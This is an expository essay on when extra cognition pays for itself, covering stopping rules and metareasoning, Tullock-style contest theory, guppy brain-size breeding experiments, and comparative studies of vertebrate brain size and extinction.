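# When more cognition stops paying for itself in competition

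## What it means for thinking to pay for itself

Cognition is the gathering, storing and processing of information to choose better actions. Animals need brain tissue for it and food to fuel that tissue, firms spend money on the wages of analysts and researchers, and operators of AI systems use computation. The same energy, money or time could be used for something else, so extra cognition pays for itself only if the improvement in actions is worth more than that other use.

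A job candidate who spends one evening reading about the employer will probably interview much better than one who has read nothing. The second evening helps less, and the sixth may not help at all, although each takes just as much time. If all the candidates prepare for a week, still only one gets the job, and everyone's chances may be about the same as before. The interview is a competitive environment, a setting in which one party's payoff depends on how well or how efficiently the others perform.

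When does an extra unit of cognition bring a competitor more than the resources it uses? Biology is relevant because natural selection acts on both the benefits of a brain and the energy needed to feed it, among animals that compete for food and mates. Economics is relevant because markets put a price on analysis and research, and because economists have a well-developed theory of rivals who spend to beat each other. In machine learning, developers can measure how much computation an AI system uses to think and decide how much accuracy each increase must add. The answer also matters for forecasts about AI systems that improve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue for those forecasts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

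### The stopping rule

The marginal return on cognition is the extra benefit from one more unit, compared with that unit's cost. A buyer should keep buying until the next unit would return less than it costs.

Suppose a firm has a technical problem whose solution is worth 100. It can hire consultants at 5 each. They all work at the same time, without seeing one another's results, and each has a probability of 0.2 of finding the solution. Finding it twice is worth no more than finding it once. The first consultant therefore adds 100 × 0.2 = 20. The second adds something only if the first fails, which happens with probability 0.8, so the second adds 16. The nth consultant adds

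100 × 0.2 × 0.8^(n−1).

The seventh consultant adds 5.2, slightly more than the fee, but the eighth adds 4.2 and is not worth hiring. Seven consultants solve the problem with probability 0.79, and the firm can expect to keep 44 after paying them 35.

The average return can mislead here. With twelve consultants, the average is still 7.8 per head, above the fee of 5, but the twelfth has added only 1.7. A firm that kept hiring as long as the average exceeded the fee would stop at nineteen consultants and keep less than 4 of the 100.

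The result also depends on the firm having to buy the attempts in one batch. Returns fall in the batch because the firm pays for attempts that duplicate another success. If the consultants worked one after another and the firm could stop at the first success, each attempt would be worth 20, however many had failed before. On average, the firm would need five attempts, spend 25 and keep 75. This assumes that failures reveal nothing about whether the problem has a solution, though after fifteen of them a real firm would start to wonder whether it had one.

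The formal version of this rule in computer science goes back to Russell and Wefald's 1991 work on rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. Following their work, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the value of a computation as the expected increase in the agent's utility minus the computation's cost, usually in time or energy. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. A theorem in *Selecting Computations* (2012) shows that the expected number of computations under the best policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the solution is worth 100 to the firm and each attempt costs 5, so the best policy makes at most twenty attempts on average.

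Weighing only the next unit of thinking can make someone stop too early. Suppose an investigation has two steps, each costing 5, where the first step alone changes no decision and the two together are worth 30. Someone who looks only one step ahead sees a cost of 5 and no benefit, and stops. *Selecting Computations* attributes this tendency to the fact that changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. The remedy is to count what a step makes possible later, so *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

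This choice arises while a language model writes out its reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a stopping problem: after each paragraph, the system either answers or generates more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The user sets the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies each extra token. At a setting of 0.00001, another thousand tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. Two unfinished chains of reasoning can be equally likely to be right, yet only one may be worth continuing because it still has a promising line to follow. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence misses this difference, and Ehab and colleagues prove that on some problems it can do worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor.

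### Ceilings, irreducible error and bottlenecks

In the consultants' case returns fall smoothly. Other limits can bring them down much faster.

A ceiling is the best performance a task allows. Beyond that, more cognition does not help. The firm can do no better than a guaranteed solution, worth 100, however many consultants it hires. In noughts and crosses the ceiling is perfect play, which an attentive child can reach. People disagree about whether intelligence in general has a ceiling. The AI researcher François Chollet, in posts quoted by Asia Times, conjectured that it does. He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements eventually become marginal. He accepted that even smart humans have not quite reached the ceiling, and that machines have advantages besides intelligence, such as speed.

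Irreducible error is the part of an outcome that no reasoner could predict from the available information. Suppose the firm's customer cancels the order three times in ten for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A solution is now worth 70 on average, the first consultant adds 14 instead of 20, and the firm should stop hiring after the fifth. The consultants are as capable as before, but each adds less because chance now decides part of the outcome they were competing to influence.

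A bottleneck is an input other than cognition, such as experiments, energy or permission, that limits what more cognition can achieve. If every proposal needs a test and the firm has room to test only four, the fifth consultant adds nothing. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does not help much. He argues that people should learn to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists several things that might limit them. Experiments on cells and animals cannot be hurried. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Laws and habits slow the use of technology that already works, and physical laws cannot be broken. Even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than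 present computers can, which is irreducible error in the terms used above. Amodei expects many of the other limits to loosen with time, since a clever researcher short of data can design a better instrument.

The more the parts of a job depend on each other, the more a bottleneck limits the whole. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a collection of tasks and combines their outputs with an average that leans towards the weakest. With the harmonic mean, two equally important inputs that both start at 1 average 1. If one of them then grows without limit, the average approaches only 2. In Jones's example, a third of a research budget goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. If all those inputs became infinitely productive while people did the rest as before, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI accounted for only half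 of those inputs, the factor would be 1.44.

These results come from a model that assumes how strong the bottleneck is, and they change a great deal once AI can do more kinds of work. In the same model, infinitely capable machines that also took over 90% of the tasks now done by people could speed up progress as much as 225 times. The large gains come from extending cognition to the tasks that were limiting progress, because extra ability at a task that already goes well adds little.

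### When the rival can think too

So far the firm has been solving its problem alone. Economists study the competitive version as a contest, in which several parties spend effort or money before anyone knows who will get the prize. Litigation, lobbying and patent races are among the examples in Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field. The usual starting point is a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If one side spends x and its rival spends y, the first side wins with probability

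x^d / (x^d + y^d).

With d = 1, chances are simply proportional to spending, as in a raffle where each unit of money buys a ticket.

Suppose the prize is 100 and both sides buy cognition at the same price. If the rival spends 25, a side that spends nothing wins nothing, and its first unit of spending adds 3.8 to its expected winnings. Later units add less. The 25th adds 1.02 and the 26th adds 0.98, so the stopping rule says to spend 25. The same calculation leads the rival to spend 25. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own spending, so this is an equilibrium. Each side wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If neither had spent anything and a coin toss had decided the winner, each would have netted 50 on average.

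The private return on cognition is what an extra unit earns the competitor who buys it, and the joint return is what it earns all competitors together. In this contest the private return on the first unit is almost four times its cost, but the rival loses everything the buyer gains. The prize stays at 100, so the two together end up poorer by whatever they spend. Corchón's survey notes that equal contenders incur a cost simply to keep the chances they already had. The combined loss grows with more rivals. Ten of them spend 9 each, 90 in all, and net 1 apiece on average, whereas a free draw would have given each an average of 10.

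Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that under Tullock's formula the two sides cannot settle on spending nothing, because either could then raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty by spending the smallest amount. This is partly an artefact of a formula that depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them, so that a side that spends nothing keeps some chance of winning. In one of his numerical examples, again with a prize of 100, neither side spends anything and each keeps 50. His alternative seems closer to many contests of wits, where a competitor who has not prepared sometimes wins anyway. The waste in Tullock's contest is therefore possible elsewhere, but whether it occurs has to be checked in each case.

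The prize can also grow with the contenders' efforts, as Corchón's general model allows. The survey distinguishes fights over a monopoly, which a planner would want to stop, from research contests, which a planner might want to subsidise. The joint return can be positive when extra thought enlarges the prize.

### Decisiveness

The exponent d measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in effort or skill raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer calls it a "mass effect parameter", and *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) separates a "poor-rewarding" regime, where the exponent is below 1, from a "rich-rewarding" one, where it is 1 or more. The table shows how often a side wins with twice its rival's effort, and what happens when two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100.

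| Decisiveness (d) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Spending by each of two equal rivals | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | varies at random, 50 on average | 0 on average |

When decisiveness d is low, luck or other factors cancel most of the advantage of spending more, and equal rivals spend little. As d rises, each has more reason to outspend the other. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, confirm that up to d = 2 each side spends the prize times d/4, so at d = 2 the two together spend all of it. With a prize of 100 and d = 3, the same formula would have them spend 75 each, or 150 in total. Either would then do better to stay out. But if one stays out, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the first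 a reason to return. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, so the rivals vary their spending unpredictably. Baye and colleagues prove that the rivals' combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, and that it averages exactly the prize if they can choose any amount.

High decisiveness also changes how returns vary with effort. When d is 1 or below, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. When d is above 1, each unit at first adds more than the last. By Hirshleifer's formula, a side facing a rival's effort of 100 at d = 3 has rising returns until its own effort reaches about 79, where its chance of winning is one in three. For a competitor well behind, a little more thinking may therefore not be worthwhile even though a lot more would be, which is another form of the trap of looking one step ahead. In the limit, as d goes to infinity, the larger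 effort always wins.

Rivals are seldom equal, and often one can think at a lower cost than the other. Take d = 1 again and let one side pay half as much as the other for each unit of cognition. In equilibrium both spend the same amount, about 22, but the side with the lower cost gets twice as much cognition for it and wins two-thirds of the time. On average it nets 44 and its rival nets 11. Even the side with the advantage would do better with a coin toss, which is worth 50. Corchón shows that when rivals value the prize differently, the stronger side gains from having a contest only if it values the prize more than 2.4 times as much as the other does. The same threshold applies to differences in cost, because only the ratio of cost to value affects the result.

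An advantage in total resources is less dependable still. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the fight, and therefore often gains on the richer side. The richer side increases its lead only when the contest is decisive enough.

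## Guppies bred for larger brains

Guppies are small fish that live in the streams of Trinidad, in some places among many predators and in others among very few. In 2011 a group in Sweden led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm began to breed them for brain size. Most earlier evidence on the value of a large brain came from comparisons between species, which differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell what the brain contributes. Breeding within one species allowed a cleaner comparison between two sets of fish with the same ancestors, one with brains about a tenth larger than the other's. The group could then measure the benefits and drawbacks of the extra brain tissue.

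The researchers started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The researchers then compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length, and added the two parents' deviations together. In each stock, the young of the top fifth of pairs founded a large-brained line and the young of the bottom fifth founded a small-brained one. The researchers repeated this selection in every generation and never mated full siblings. Because this produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines, a difference that appears in all three stocks is unlikely to be due to which fish happened to found one of them.

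After two generations, the brains of guppies bred for larger brains and those bred for smaller brains differed in size by 9%, while adult body size was the same. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. The experiments did not compare either group with guppies whose brains were the size natural selection had produced.

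### Numbers, mazes and changing rules

The group's first test, reported in 2013, examined whether the fish could learn to tell two symbols from four. The researchers placed a card with two symbols on one side of a fish's tank and a card with four on the other, and put food beside only one card. After training, they showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. They trained the fish on four small symbols against two large ones but tested them on symbols of equal size, so that a fish could not succeed by looking for large or small symbols. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females. Males showed no clear difference.

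Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that this was evidence of better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish may not have fed during training and so never had a chance to connect a number with food. The large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start, been hungrier because their brains used more energy, or paid more attention to visual cues.

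Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) answered each point in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. They pointed out that the fish got no other food during the experiment and that all of them ate every day. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no preference related to brain size. The lines also did not differ in the relative size of the brain region that handles vision, although a difference might be expected if one kind of fish relied more on its eyes. The answer on hunger was weaker because it rested on a feeding test with 24 females, which could easily miss a modest difference. In a later trial by Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), reported in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, large-brained females ate an average of 47 pellets per meal and small-brained females ate 37, although a difference of that size could have arisen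 by chance.

A maze with a different reward gave better evidence. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reasoned that male guppies are short of mates rather than food, so they put a female at the end. They sent 36 males through once a day for two weeks. On the first day, large-brained and small-brained males took about equally long. Over the last three days, the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. A male swimming the shortest route at full cruising speed would need about 8 seconds, so swimming ability probably did not limit either group.

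Temperament is harder to exclude as an explanation. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that the large-brained lines are also more exploratory, and a bolder fish may learn a maze sooner simply because it settles down sooner. However, large-brained and small-brained males left the maze's starting area equally quickly.

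A larger brain did not help with every task. Boussard and colleagues trained 96 female guppies to choose between a red and a yellow disc and push it aside to reach a brine shrimp. Both discs had food underneath so that the fish could not choose by smell, but the fish could move only one of them. With the first rewarded colour, large-brained fish reached 98% correct and small-brained fish 93%, which left little room for a larger brain to improve performance. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. An animal that works out the pattern should adjust faster each time, but neither group did, and both made more errors as the switches went on.

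Within each week of trials, large-brained females still learned the new colour faster. But they made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old colour better.

### What the larger brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses over 20% of its energy. Yet humans at rest use about as much energy for their weight as chimpanzees, whose brains are a third of the size. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a smaller gut offsets the energy used by the larger brain, since the gut also uses a lot of energy. Under their expensive tissue hypothesis, a larger brain can evolve only if other organs that use a lot of energy shrink to match.

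The guppies fitted the prediction within two generations. Guts were 8% smaller in large-brained females and 20% smaller in large-brained males than in the small-brained lines. The large-brained fish also had fewer offspring, with a reduction of 19% in the 2013 paper and about 15% in a later paper from the group. Aiello was wary of extending the result to other animals. She said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that species seem to compensate for large brains in various ways, and that she would like to see the same experiment in mammals such as mice.

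In their 2015 study of feeding and growth, Kotrschal and colleagues found no reliable evidence that guppies with larger brains and smaller guts ate more or got more out of their food. With plentiful food, the fish absorbed about 26% of the energy in it regardless of brain size, so the smaller gut did not noticeably reduce what they got from a meal. However, guppies produce so little waste that the team had to pool the droppings of 180 fish into twelve measurements, and only a large difference in absorption would have shown up.

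The disadvantage was that large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, though there was no difference in size at two years. A few weeks of slow growth matter to a guppy because small fish mature later and are easier for predators to eat.

Selection for larger brains also weakened some immune defences. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) swapped single scales between large-brained and small-brained fish and scored how strongly each fish rejected the foreign scale. Large-brained fish reacted more weakly in the first eight days, when the body relies on its general, inborn defences. The two groups did not differ after a second swap three weeks later, which tested the defences the body builds against something it has met before. The experiment involved 60 fish and no disease, so it is unclear how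 many more large-brained guppies would fall ill in a stream. They might also use their brains to avoid infection, for instance by keeping away from contaminated food.

The shorter lifespan is the most striking disadvantage of the larger brains. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept fish from the six lines in individual tanks with ample food and no predators until they died. Small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and large-brained fish for 1,044, or 18% less. (The paper's figure of 22% is the same gap as a share of the shorter life.) Slower growth and faster ageing harm an animal whether or not its brain ever helps it escape danger. In the safe tanks, the large-brained fish had these disadvantages without any survival benefit to offset them.

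How much a constant disadvantage matters still depends on the environment. A guppy that will probably be eaten in its first year loses little if it would age faster in its third year.

Energy probably links all these drawbacks, but the group had not shown this directly. As of 2019, they had not measured the metabolic rate of the two kinds of fish.

### One pike cichlid per stream

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether a larger brain helps a guppy stay alive in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They built six artificial streams in a large ring-shaped tank and stocked each with 800 adult guppies that had never met a predator, divided equally between large- and small-brained males and females. Coloured marks under the skin identified the groups. Each stream sloped from shallows, where the guppies were safe, to a pool 40 centimetres deep.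 During six weeks without predators, 57 of the 4,800 fish disappeared, with no difference between the brain sizes. In week seven the researchers put one pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies in Trinidad, into each stream, and from then on they counted the survivors every week. They had decided in advance to stop when average survival in the last of the four groups had fallen to about half, which happened in week 20.

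| Group | Alive at week 20 |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

Between six and seven more of every hundred females survived in the large-brained lines, a relative increase of 15%. The small difference among males could easily be due to chance. Old age and hunger are unlikely to explain the gap among females, because the fish were about a year old at most and had almost as much food as they could eat. The predators did not all behave alike, though. One hid and hardly ate, so the researchers replaced it. Another killed guppies at twice the usual rate until the researchers gave it extra food.

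Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which helps them judge whether it is hunting but can get them eaten. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) filmed 336 fish from the same lines, alone or in small groups, with a painted fishing lure that resembled a pike cichlid. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections. They may need less information to judge the danger, in which case a larger brain helps by reducing the time they spend near predators. However, because a lure never attacks, the experiment could not test whether their judgements were any better.

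Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that the males' colour cancelled the benefit of a larger brain. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, had found that large-brained males have orange spots 11.8% larger and iridescent patches 31.8% larger than small-brained males. Bright colours attract females but also make males easier for predators to see. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not check whether the predators had taken the most colourful males. A simpler possibility is that there was no benefit to cancel, since brain size made no difference to how males inspected the lure in van der Bijl and colleagues' films. If colour did cancel the benefit, survival understates what large-brained males gain, because their brighter colours also help them win mates.

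Which part of the brain grows may also matter. Researchers in Stockholm have since bred guppies for the size of the telencephalon, a region involved in learning and memory. After five generations, its size differed by about 10% between the lines. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports quicker group decisions in the lines with the larger telencephalon, while *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* finds no effect on how shoals move together.

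### Wild guppies with many predators and few

If predators make the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks, wild guppies should have larger brains where predators are common. Trinidad is a good place to test this because waterfalls keep most large fish out of the upper streams, but studies there have produced conflicting results.

Kotrschal, Deacon and colleagues (2017) collected female guppies from 16 sites for *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild*. The females had larger brains at sites with a greater mass of predatory prawns, which can climb past waterfalls. The link with pike cichlids, the predator in the stream experiment, was too weak to be sure of, and the number of predator species made no difference.

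Adam Reddon and colleagues compared guppies above and below waterfalls in two rivers. Males from the stretches with more predators had brains 17% heavier for their size, but females did not, the reverse of the pattern in the artificial streams. The group also raised young guppies in the laboratory, regularly exposing some to the sight and smell of a predator. According to the British Ecological Society's *Male guppies grow larger brains in response to predator exposure*, the exposed males had brains 21% heavier than the other males. Some of the difference between wild populations may therefore develop within a fish's lifetime, without inherited change.

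Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (2022) found in *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* that brain size varied with predation across 18 populations in Colombia, but again differently in the two sexes. They measured predation roughly, by counting the main predator species present at each site.

The most awkward result comes from guppies that researchers moved in 2008 and 2009 from a dangerous river to four streams without pike cichlids. Their brains should have shrunk, because the fish had less need to outwit predators. In *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020) examined descendants of fish collected eight or nine years later, bred in the laboratory to remove the effects of upbringing. Brains were about 12% larger in two of the populations and 6% larger in a third, though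 the smaller increase might be chance. They had hardly changed in the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues speculate that food was plentiful while the new populations were still small, which would have made it easier to get the energy a large brain needs.

Field comparisons like these mix several causes, because predators eat guppies but also leave more food for the survivors by thinning out the population. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, tried to isolate the effect of killing, using ordinary guppies instead of the selected lines. They put 180 fish at a time in a tank with a pike cichlid and kept others behind clear walls, where they could see and smell the predator but not be eaten. When between 13% and 23% of the exposed fish were left, the surviving large females had larger brains for their size than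 the protected large females, the surviving small females had smaller ones than their protected counterparts, and males showed no difference. Predators seem to select for brain size, but not always in the same direction.

The figures from the selected lines suggest one reason for the disorder. With a pike cichlid in the stream, a large-brained female was 15% more likely to survive to week 20. If she also has 15% fewer young, she leaves 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 times as many as a small-brained female. With the 2013 figure of 19% fewer, the ratio is 0.93. This estimate is crude because it combines brood sizes from safe tanks with thirteen weeks of survival under one kind of predator. The survival advantage could keep growing after week 20, while slower growth and weaker immunity would count against it. But if the gains and losses from a larger brain are anywhere near that close, a richer food supply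 or a different predator could give either brain size the advantage. Kotrschal and colleagues expect small brains and large broods to do better where predators are few and food is abundant, and large brains to do better where predators are many and food is scarce or patchy.

The experiments measured survival and reproduction in separate groups of fish under controlled conditions, so the researchers could quantify particular costs and benefits within one species. They did not measure the net effect, which is how many surviving young a large-brained female leaves over her lifetime in a real stream, where she also has to find her own food and fight off parasites.

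## Brain size and survival across vertebrate species

The average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a fish, amphibian or reptile of the same body size. Larger brains generally improve an animal's senses, movements and ability to learn, so it is puzzling that most vertebrate lineages have stayed small-brained. In the guppy experiments, the benefits of a larger brain seemed to roughly equal the drawbacks within one species. Biologists have also compared hundreds or thousands of species to find out where large brains evolved and whether they help a species survive. In these comparisons, "large" usually means large for the animal's body weight.

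The benefits of larger brains seem to be widespread. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, review evidence that larger-brained species find more new ways of getting food, avoid predators better and more often survive when people release them in unfamiliar places. But these benefits alone don't explain why brain size varies so much between species. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, point out that even the birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains for their size than fishes with more complex ones.

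### A cost that animals cannot cut

The expensive brain hypothesis holds that energy limits brain size even where a larger brain would be useful. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and needs a constant supply. A starving animal can move less, stop growing or put off breeding, but it cannot safely cut its brain's energy use, because an interruption generally does lasting harm. The brain's energy needs are therefore largely fixed, whether or not the animal has anything difficult to work out. A few hungry weeks each year may limit brain size more than the average food supply does.

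A lineage can fuel a larger brain by finding more food, or by using less energy for growth, digestion or reproduction. The smaller guts of the large-brained guppies may save energy in this way.

Growing a brain is harder than maintaining one. A young animal has to feed its brain before it is much use for finding food, and van Schaik and colleagues argue that many young birds and mammals would use more energy than they could gather on their own. Parents can make up the shortfall through egg yolk, the womb, milk or food they bring to the nest. Bird species whose parents feed the hatchlings have larger adult brains than species whose chicks find their own food.

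van Schaik and colleagues also describe an analysis of 1,176 bird species in which longer feeding by parents went with larger brains. Once the analysis took parental feeding into account, the links between brain size and group size, lasting social bonds or way of life practically disappeared. That would suggest that the ability to pay for a brain matters more than the demand for one. But researchers can measure parental feeding more precisely than social complexity, and the better-measured trait tends to win in this kind of analysis.

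### Large newborns and warm bodies

Song, Griesser and van Schaik tested the cost account across all the main groups of vertebrates. They compared adult brain size in 2,580 species with newborn size, their measure of how much parents invest in each offspring. Among mammals, birds, and sharks and their relatives, species with larger newborns had larger brains as adults. The researchers found no reliable link in amphibians, reptiles or the ray-finned fishes, which include most familiar fish. They also found none among cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs, but they did find a link in some groups whose parents guard or carry their eggs.

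Large newborns are evidently not enough for a species to evolve a large brain, since hagfishes and coelacanths have remarkably large young but small brains. The second part of the study therefore looked at body temperature in 1,059 species. When a cold-blooded animal cools down, its body uses much less energy but its brain uses only a little less, so the brain's share of the total grows.

Species with larger newborns or warmer bodies tended to have larger brains, and each trait strengthened the other's effect. The model measures every trait in standard deviations, or typical distances from the average species. At an average body temperature, newborns one standard deviation larger go with brains 0.23 standard deviations larger. This figure rises to 0.34 in species whose body temperature is one standard deviation above average and falls to 0.12 in species one below. The same increase in newborn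 size, which reflects extra investment by parents, thus goes with almost three times as much extra brain size in the warmer species as in the cooler ones.

Sharks and their relatives are a useful check because most are cold-blooded, yet their brains are about as large for their body size as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. About half the species in the sample nourish their embryos, and on average they live in water about 3 °C warmer than ray-finned fishes do. Song and colleagues had to use water temperature as a stand-in for the body temperature of fish, which probably underestimates how warm sharks are, since some keep their bodies up to 20 °C warmer than the surrounding water.

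In terms of the stopping rule, these results suggest that extra brain tissue is useful to many vertebrates but that the burden of supporting it varies greatly. Newborn size is better evidence for this than temperature, because food from a parent changes who supplies the energy for a growing brain without changing what the brain can do. However, clever parents may also be better at raising large young. Temperature is harder to interpret because a cold brain works less well, so warmth both reduces the burden of having a larger brain and increases its benefit.

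An animal's energy use does not by itself set the limit on brain size. Song and colleagues found no direct link between resting metabolic rate and brain size among 177 birds and 240 mammals after allowing for temperature and newborn size. They lacked the data to test this in cold-blooded animals.

Marsupials provide some independent support for the idea that larger brains involve biological trade-offs. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* reports no clear sign that any way of life had favoured larger brains. The only clear pattern was that marsupials with larger brains have smaller litters.

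### Frogs in changeable climates

The cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes that a large brain protects an animal against change by helping it work out new responses, such as switching to other food in a bad season. As this predicts, Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found that across 384 species, birds with larger brains for their size tended to live longer, even after accounting for clutch size, latitude and several other influences.

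The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about seasonal habitats. Where the seasons differ more, brains should be larger if flexible behaviour gets animals through the lean months, but smaller if a large brain needs more energy than those months provide. Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, tested this with 171 male frogs of 30 species from the mountains of south-western China. Species from places where temperature varied more over the year had smaller brains, as the energy hypothesis predicts. Variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season made no clear difference.

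Studies of birds have mostly found the opposite, with larger brains in more variable climates. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the energy brain tissue uses. Gram for gram, a cold-blooded animal's brain uses as much energy as a warm-blooded animal's, but its whole body uses less than a tenth as much. An extra gram of brain therefore takes more than ten times as large a share of a frog's energy as it would of the energy of a bird of the same weight. Because cold-blooded animals also have brains about a tenth the size, the two groups use roughly the same share of their energy on their brains.

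The frog result is fairly fragile. In the simplest analysis it only just passed the usual statistical threshold, and the researchers did not measure how much food the frogs had. Song, Griesser and colleagues (2023), in *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?*, estimated seasonal food supply from satellite images of plant growth and found no link with brain size in 350 species. Plant growth is a crude measure of what a frog eats, but cold-blooded animals may also need less food in the months when it is scarce.

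Winter may affect brain size more than hunger does. In *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions*, Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated how long each of 116 frog and toad species stays dormant. Species with longer dormancy had smaller brains and more body fat for their size. They seem to survive the winter by storing energy and staying inactive rather than by relying on cognition.

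It is also uncertain how much cognition these frogs gave up. In Luo and colleagues' seasonal species, the optic tectum, which handles vision, shrank the most, while the telencephalon shrank only in proportion to the rest of the brain. Brain size is a rough proxy for cognition in general, because much of the brain deals with the senses and movement. One group of fishes, for example, has greatly enlarged brain regions for sensing electric fields. Even among humans, brain size explains only a modest part of the differences in intelligence.

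### Which mammals die out

If large brains protect animals against change, they should also protect species against extinction. Many of the world's large mammals disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, while the climate shifted and humans spread to new continents. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the size of the brain cavity in 50 species that died out in that period and 291 living species. For the same body weight, the survivors' brains were 83% larger on average.

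Much of that gap is between whole branches of the mammal family tree. The order that includes sloths and anteaters has small brains and has lost its largest species. Its largest extinct member in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while its largest living one, the giant anteater, weighs 24 kilograms. Elephants have large brains, and the African elephant weighs about a third as much as the largest extinct species in its order. The survivors' advantage in brain size fell to 53% when Dembitzer and colleagues accounted for the order each species belongs to, and to 14% when they accounted for the full family tree.

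These corrections matter because related species inherit many of the same traits. Ten extinct ground sloths may all have died out because of something else they had in common, so they don't count as ten separate tests of whether a small brain is dangerous. Many of the small-brained giants lived in South America and Australia, where extinctions were heaviest and the animals had no experience of human hunters. The 14% figure is therefore the most useful one, and body size was still the stronger predictor of which species died out. The comparison between warm- and cold-blooded animals has a similar weakness. It covers many species, but birds and mammals each became warm-blooded only once.

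Older extinctions show the same pattern. Eric Abelson studied 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period, except among the heaviest tenth.

The pattern is reversed among living mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, examined 474 species, using threat levels from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. They used path analysis to compare how well different diagrams of which trait influences which fit the data. In the best-fitting diagram, larger brains lead to longer pregnancies and later weaning, which in turn raise the threat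 of extinction. Brain size had no further effect, except in primates, where larger brains were associated with still greater risk. *phylopath*, a paper that introduces software for such analyses, reaches the same conclusion from the same data.

The 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit showed the same link between slow reproduction and risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no pattern among another 40 species that had lost habitat without being hunted, but with so few species they could easily have missed one.

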